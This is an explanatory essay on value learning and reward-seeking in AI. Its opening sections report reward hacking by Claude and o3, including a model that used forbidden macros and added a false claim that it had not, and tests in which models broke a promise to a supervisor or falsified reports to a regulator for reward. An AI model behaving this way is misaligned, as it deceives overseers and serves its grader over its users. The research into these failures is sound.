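There is now some direct evidence of models acting against a request they seem to have understood. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in descriptions of its internal activity. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were "penalised", converted them back into internal activity and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The result was fragile, since small changes to the prompt affected it and it didn't seem to hold through Claude's public interface.

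A less artificial case came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The task was to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts for generating code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating, and researchers can train simple detectors to pick it up. If a model carries a signal that it is cheating and cheats anyway, a better understanding of the task won't necessarily stop the cheating.

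### Following the user or the grader

In these examples, the models seem to have been following whatever scored their work instead of the person who asked for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes this more common. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

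This is hard to measure because a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore had to make the two goals conflict. They did this by training the models further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers written as if certain claims were true. They didn't put the claims in the prompt because models can treat what a prompt says as unreliable.

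One test used two ways of writing the same computer code, list comprehensions and for-loops. The researchers made two copies of a model. The documents for one implied that graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops, while the documents for the other implied the reverse. They then calculated

gap = (use of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (use of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

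For example, if the two copies used comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the percentages were reversed, the gap would be −40, and the model would be following the users' preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero. Changing only the grader's preference would have been less informative, because a model that started writing comprehensions might have inferred that users wanted them too.

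Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. They also ran similar tests that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, and others without the grader, such as users against the leadership. The gaps in the tests without the grader stayed small, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

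They also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already had reason to know. Another group had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up a weaker tendency to cheat. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, the method correctly identified which of the three each model favoured on short programming tasks.

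This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader instead of its users, even when it has information about what both want. In Wentworth's argument, a long training run may give a model enough feedback to learn about the grader, after which using human values would no longer be the best strategy. But the evidence comes mainly from one run, and o3's released version also had safety training. A preference between two styles of code is also weak evidence about deeper values. A reader of the forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, wondered whether the method works partly because models haven't yet learned to distrust documents in their training data.

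The tests of honesty are more worrying. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers again made two copies of each version. One copy's documents implied that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The two copies of the early version behaved similarly, but the two copies of the late version behaved very differently. Designers who tested only the late copy that expected a reward for honesty could easily have concluded that it valued honesty.

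## Adding information that prediction leaves out

Some researchers no longer rely on predictive accuracy alone and have proposed other sources of information about what people want. Some would write down rules for distinguishing what people want from their mistakes. Others would learn a person's typical mistakes, model what the person believed, or ask people how an AI should understand them.

### Telling a bias from a taste

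Armstrong's theorem shows that an observer needs normative assumptions to separate a person's wants from their mistakes, so he looked for such assumptions. *Normative assumptions* describes regret as an everyday source of these assumptions. Someone who thinks "I shouldn't have done that" usually concludes that they wanted the opposite.

The missing information can be surprisingly small. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes an auction of chocolate in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the chocolate is worth to them. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a number, either 60 or 0 at random, then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". One man bids as follows.

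| Number mentioned | Milk, "sweet" | Dark, "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The bidder may value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, with anchoring moving each bid by €10. Or he may have no such bias and get €10 worth of pleasure from naming a price close to a number he has just heard. He may even prefer dark chocolate, if the words "sweet" and "sour" also move his bids by €10, either by misleading him or because he really enjoys chocolate more under a pleasant name. There are thus two explanations for the numbers and three for the words, including that the words have no effect. Picking the right one of the six combinations takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

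An obvious test is to let the man choose the number himself. If he enjoys naming prices close to the number, he should choose 0, so that he can do so and pay little. If he knows that he is prone to anchoring, he should choose the amount he would have bid anyway. But we could also explain the second choice without a bias, by assuming that he likes choosing such numbers. That sounds contrived because we already assume that people want money and rarely have preferences like this. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, and that designers have to supply them.

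In *Anchoring vs taste*, Armstrong tries to state one such assumption exactly. A person watches a film scene in which a wheel lands on either £0.01 or £100, then offers £1 or £3 respectively for a bar of chocolate. In another scene, somebody bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts, and the person offers £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does. The two patterns of behaviour have the same form, so he looks at how the person reaches the price.

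Armstrong imagines a mind with two parts. A "modeller" selects the relevant facts and sends them to an "assessor", which returns a price. The assessor also receives the film directly. In a humanlike mind, the modeller selects the nuts but not the wheel, so the wheel can affect the price only by influencing the assessor directly. Armstrong adds a normative assumption that facts the modeller leaves out are irrelevant to the person's reward. Under this assumption, anchoring is a bias and the liking for nuts is probably a preference.

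Another mind could behave identically even if its modeller mentioned the wheel and left out the nuts. By the same assumption, that mind would have a preference about wheels and a bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion, but he wouldn't call the mind's owner human.

This shows how examining the brain could distinguish two people who behave alike, but it assumes that someone can find the modeller in a real brain and identify the signal for nuts. It also does little to classify the craving of a smoker who wants to quit. She is usually well aware of her craving and takes it into account, so her modeller passes it on, and the assumption gives no reason to call it a bias. Armstrong knew that some cases would be hard. In *Three anchorings*, he compares three situations in which a person pays different prices for chocolates that differ in one detail, and calls one clearly a bias, one clearly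 a preference and one debatable.

### Using what people agree about

Armstrong recognised the strange mind as inhuman by comparing it with his own idea of what people want. *Humans interpreting humans* turns this into another normative assumption, that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence of what that person's preferences and rationality really are. For example, most people agree that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that somebody who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The people being described would usually agree too.

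A reader objected that people may agree about signals without knowing what is behind them. Both people in a quarrel can see that one of them is angry, but an outsider might not know whether the anger is a friend's brief tantrum, a threat to kill or a joke. An AI that relies on the assumption will also repeat people's mistakes. One of the two smokers who tell their families they want to quit says it only to keep the peace. If her family believes her, an AI that trusts the family will be wrong about her.

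In 2020 Armstrong described an optimistic scenario in which designers label a few agreed cases, such as an instance of anchoring that everyone calls a bias, and the AI works out rough categories of preference, belief and bias from them. It could then use psychology papers and novels as information about people, rather than only as more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise. Anchoring may have more in common with a taste for nuts than with racial bias or hindsight bias, so an AI that has seen a few biases might still misclassify the next one. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories would be unclear. GPT-3's sensible answers about Kasparov suggest that the optimistic scenario was nearer the truth for ordinary cases, but they are much weaker evidence about debatable ones.

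Sammy Martin, who commented on the essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people give less weight to the future in their actions than in their stated preferences. If people's wants are the same in both cases but their biases differ, the differences between what they do and what they approve of should reveal the biases.

The smoker's numbers show how far this gets. Her smoking tells us that *d* + *b* = 1.39, where *d* is how much more she values smoking than abstaining and *b* is her craving. Suppose her approval of smoking, measured on the same scale, is −2. Approval can be biased too, perhaps by a wish to look respectable, so write

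*d* + *a* = −2,

where *a* is that bias. Subtracting gives *b* − *a* = 3.39. If her approval is unbiased, she has a craving of 3.39 and wants to quit. If she has no craving, *a* is −3.39, and she likes smoking but is ashamed to say so. The comparison reveals that there is a bias somewhere, and how large it is if there is only one. It doesn't reveal whether the bias is in what she does or in what she says. Martin accepted that designers would still have to label some biases, but hoped that they would need fewer labels.

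### Learning biases from data

Writing down every human bias looks hopeless, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Shah described this experiment to AXRP. The paper opens with a student who starts an essay a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An AI that attributes this to the wrong bias, such as too much concern for the present, might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

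Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. Five others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid being tempted, looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated how reliably they could control their steps, or underestimated it. The remaining six were noisy versions of these. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the neural network that served as the planner, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

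They tried two algorithms, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. One also needs some tasks in which designers already know what the person wants:

1. Adjust the planner until it reproduces the person's behaviour in 7,000 grids with known rewards.
2. Freeze the planner.
3. In 1,000 other grids, adjust the rewards until the planner's output matches what the person did.

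The other algorithm needs no known rewards, but assumes that the person is close to rational:

1. Train the planner to copy a perfectly rational agent in 7,000 simulated grids.
2. Use it to make a first guess at the person's rewards in 8,000 grids.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they reproduce the person's behaviour.

The researchers scored the results by having an ideal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the greatest possible true reward it earned. They also moved the walls in the grids and checked how well each method predicted the person's next moves. The table gives the prediction results for the perfectly rational person. Several moves are often equally good, so even a good method will predict many moves incorrectly.

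| Method | Share of possible reward, average over all twelve people | Correct predictions, perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start near rationality, then learn both | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The bottom row is unusually direct evidence for Steiner's doubt. The method that predicted best, even after the walls moved, recovered almost nothing of what the person wanted. It earned 2.6% for each of the twelve people, which suggests that its rewards carried hardly any information about them.

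Shah and colleagues reached a mixed verdict because a neural network is an inaccurate planner. When they replaced it with an exact calculation, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% for the perfectly rational person, compared with about 87% for the two learning algorithms. They concluded that learning biases helped much less than using a network hurt. That seems a little harsh, since testing on a rational person favours a method that assumes rationality. Averaged over all twelve people, the exact calculation earned only 71.9%, and for two of the noisy people it earned less than 9%. Oddly, it also predicted only 25.7% of the rational person's moves in the new grids, although it had recovered that person's rewards best.

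The assumptions are harder to defend outside a simulation. The researchers themselves call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people use different rules of thumb for different things. Designers could learn how the smoker plans from her chess games, where they know she wants to win, but those games wouldn't show any craving for cigarettes. Starting with a model of her as nearly rational is no safer, because a nearly rational person who smokes on 80% of occasions presumably likes smoking.

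Later work mostly kept some explicit theory of how people choose. *Human irrationality* found that a known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one example, a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

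### Modelling what an evaluator believes

People who rate an AI's work can also mislead it by misunderstanding what it did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes adding a model of what the evaluator believed. With a model showing that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, the AI could infer that they approved of grasping, and stop just holding the hand in front of the ball.

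They describe each outcome by its features. Let λ_*i* be how much of feature *i* the outcome really contains, ε_*i* how much the evaluator believes it contains, and *R_i* how much the evaluator likes that feature. Then

true value = Σ_*i* λ_*i* *R_i*,

feedback = Σ_*i* ε_*i* *R_i*.

Designers who know the beliefs can work out *R* from the feedback, and then use it to calculate the true value of any outcome.

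In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. What matters to her is how much rule-breaking (*R*₁), non-linear storytelling (*R*₂), scariness (*R*₃) and moral instruction (*R*₄) they contain. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give

*R*₁ + *R*₄ = −3,

*R*₂ + *R*₄ = 1,

*R*₃ + *R*₄ = 0,

3*R*₂ + 2*R*₄ = 4.

The only solution is *R*₁ = −2, *R*₂ = 2, *R*₃ = 1 and *R*₄ = −1. Alice likes scary stories told out of order, and dislikes rule-breaking and morals. Four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any other story.

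The method can also leave *R* undetermined. Suppose a programmer rates four pieces of code and overlooks the only security flaw in them. The ratings are consistent with the programmer either loving or hating security flaws, so an AI might start adding flaws on purpose. Rating one more piece of code, with a flaw the programmer notices, would show which is true, even if the programmer still overlooked the original flaw. So evaluators needn't catch every problem, as long as they sometimes catch each kind and the designers know when the evaluators have missed one. In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to *R* that alters the true value of some outcome without changing any of the feedback.

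Designers are unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator thinks in, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. A model "covers" the evaluator's true belief model if, for any preferences the evaluator might have, some setting of the covering model gives the same feedback and the same true values. A covering model can include features and distinctions that the evaluator doesn't use. They prove that fitting a covering model to the feedback gives the correct value of every outcome if the model leaves no ambiguity.

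But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. In another example, an evaluator watches only from below as a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, and doesn't care about mirror images. A model that gives every arrangement its own reward covers this evaluator. But it could also add 1 point for pressing the button in one arrangement and subtract 1 for pressing it in the mirror image. The two look alike from below, so the feedback would stay the same. Designers can remove the ambiguity by requiring mirror images to have equal rewards. They therefore need a model expressive enough to include the evaluator's way of thinking, but restricted enough for the feedback to determine its settings. Somebody who knows what the evaluator ignores can solve this exact version of Steiner's original difficulty.

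To use this in practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a capable AI model run in two ways. One version would represent outcomes as accurately as it could, and the other would represent them as the evaluator understands them. Designers would fit *R* to the evaluator's feedback using features from the second version, then apply it to features from the first. In the example of the diamond in the vault, they would interpret the ratings with the help of a human simulator and judge the plans with a direct translator. They would not have to find the translation between the AI's features and the evaluator's, as long as a linear one exists and fits both what the evaluator believes and what is true.

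The paper describes imitating the evaluator's understanding as the most speculative part of the proposal. Designers might ask the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. But a prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that a statement is false even while the model is asserting it. The paper offers a theory and a plausible plan, but does not test the proposal.

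A bigger limitation for value learning is that the method corrects only false beliefs. It could help with Ben, who took anchovies because he thought the can held tuna. But a smoker who approves of a cigarette during a craving knows that it is a cigarette, so λ and ε are the same and the method does not correct her approval. Designers could represent one evaluator's feedback and values with a model whose only feature was "goodness", but they would already have to know how good everything was to build it.

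### A strawberry as people see it

Steiner wanted an AI to copy the whole human way of understanding people, which he called an artificial intentional stance. His example is a person who wants to eat a strawberry. Designers might train an AI to model the world as accurately as possible, then add rules that treat this one person as an agent with desires. Steiner thought this would fail because the AI would still describe the strawberry in its own terms, perhaps as molecules.

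When people think about someone wanting a strawberry, they think of the strawberry as something a person can get and eat, rather than in terms of its biochemistry. The psychologist James J. Gibson called such possibilities "affordances". A door affords opening and locking to most people, while an experienced thief may also see ways around the lock. A model of a person's wants therefore has to describe the rest of the world in terms of what people can do with it. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes stances as "part of complete languages for talking about the world". The AI would also have to plan in this language, or its understanding of people would have no effect on what it did.

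Training the human stance for accuracy would defeat its purpose, because the stance is supposed to differ from the more accurate model the AI already has. Steiner concluded that the AI needs information from people about people. Language models have since received an enormous amount of this information, and the experiments with bags of sweets suggest that they learned the human stance fairly well from text, including its tendency to assume too much rationality.

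But people don't share a single stance in every detail. A doctor may describe a smoker's craving as a symptom, her sister may call it weakness, and a friend who also smokes may see it as one of the things she likes. Copying how people in general understand one another doesn't settle which of these views an AI should adopt when it deals with the smoker.

### Asking people how to model them

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on Goodhart's law, Steiner tried to answer this by treating the choice of model as another thing people have preferences about. These are meta-preferences, a term that also covers people's preferences about their own preferences. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, he calls smoking a very clear example, since a smoker may want not to want cigarettes. But he adds that we could spell this out in several ways, because preferences are patterns people use to predict and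 talk about one another, not computer code written in their brains.

An AI would begin with a rough model of people and use it to infer, from what they say and do, how they want an AI to understand them. It would then revise the model to fit what it inferred and repeat the process. It could keep a separate, more accurate model for predicting the effects of its plans.

This leads to the regress that worried Steiner in 2019. To learn how the smoker wants an AI to model her, the AI must interpret her, which requires a model of her. If a bad model makes the AI misunderstand how she wants to be modeled, its correction to the model may also be wrong.

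A small invented example shows when this matters. Let *w* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI gives to what the smoker says as opposed to what she does. The AI uses this weight to interpret the evidence about how she wants to be understood, and so arrives at a new weight. Suppose that

new *w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*.

An AI that begins by ignoring her words moves from 0 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, while one that begins by ignoring her actions moves from 1 to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. Both approach 0.8, so the starting point doesn't affect the result and the regress is harmless.

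Now suppose the new weight is 0.9 whenever *w* is above 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. An AI that starts at 0.6 listens when she says "judge me by my resolutions", and settles at 0.9. An AI that starts at 0.4 notices mainly that she breaks her resolutions, infers that they don't matter much to her, and settles at 0.1. Each AI's model agrees with the meta-preferences it infers, so nothing inside the process shows that either is wrong.

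Steiner expected the result to depend partly on the starting point. Somebody has to tell the AI to learn from human beings and not, say, from the evolutionary process that made them. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that people can want an AI to reason about them in a certain way without any deep justification. That is a reasonable answer to somebody who demands proof that the human stance is correct, but it is less help to a designer choosing between starting at 0.4 and 0.6. The essay leaves open how simple the starting state can be, how to draw out people's higher-order preferences, and how those preferences should change the learning procedure.

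People's meta-preferences may also be poor guides. Someone can be confident but badly informed about how an AI should interpret them, or can sincerely wish not to need rest. Many people will have no opinion about how an AI should weigh their words against their actions. This would at least keep the regress short, but designers would have to choose the weighting themselves.

### What each proposal takes as settled

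If every standard for a good model of humans needed another standard to justify it, nobody could build such a model. All these proposals avoid this problem by taking something as settled. They differ in what they take as settled and whether anyone can change it later.

Armstrong takes as settled the judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that a spinning wheel shouldn't affect the price of chocolate. Designers can write these down and other people can check them, but people tend to disagree in the cases where an AI most needs help. Steiner thinks his own approach has a lot in common with Armstrong's, since both men think that people's preferences are partly undefined and that people may fill in the gaps in ways that seem good to them. He is less keen than Armstrong to build imperfect models with today's tools.

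The algorithm that uses known rewards assumes that someone can already tell what a person wants in some tasks. That is plausible for chess, but it only helps with other tasks if the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in them. The algorithm that starts near rationality assumes that people mostly do what is good for them by their own standards. Nothing in either algorithm checks these assumptions.

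Lang and Forré treat the evaluator's judgment as final once the AI has accounted for what the evaluator failed to see. Stopping there is probably the most practical choice when people are checking code or watching a robot, because the main danger is that they miss something. It is a poor choice if the evaluator's own wants conflict with each other.

Only Steiner's proposal lets people revise the standard, but it is also the least developed, with no algorithm or experiment. A modest version would be to ask the smoker on a calm day how an AI should treat her cravings, and to follow her answer when she next wants a cigarette. Many smokers would probably welcome that. But before asking her, the designers would already have decided that what she says when calm should take priority over what she wants during a craving.
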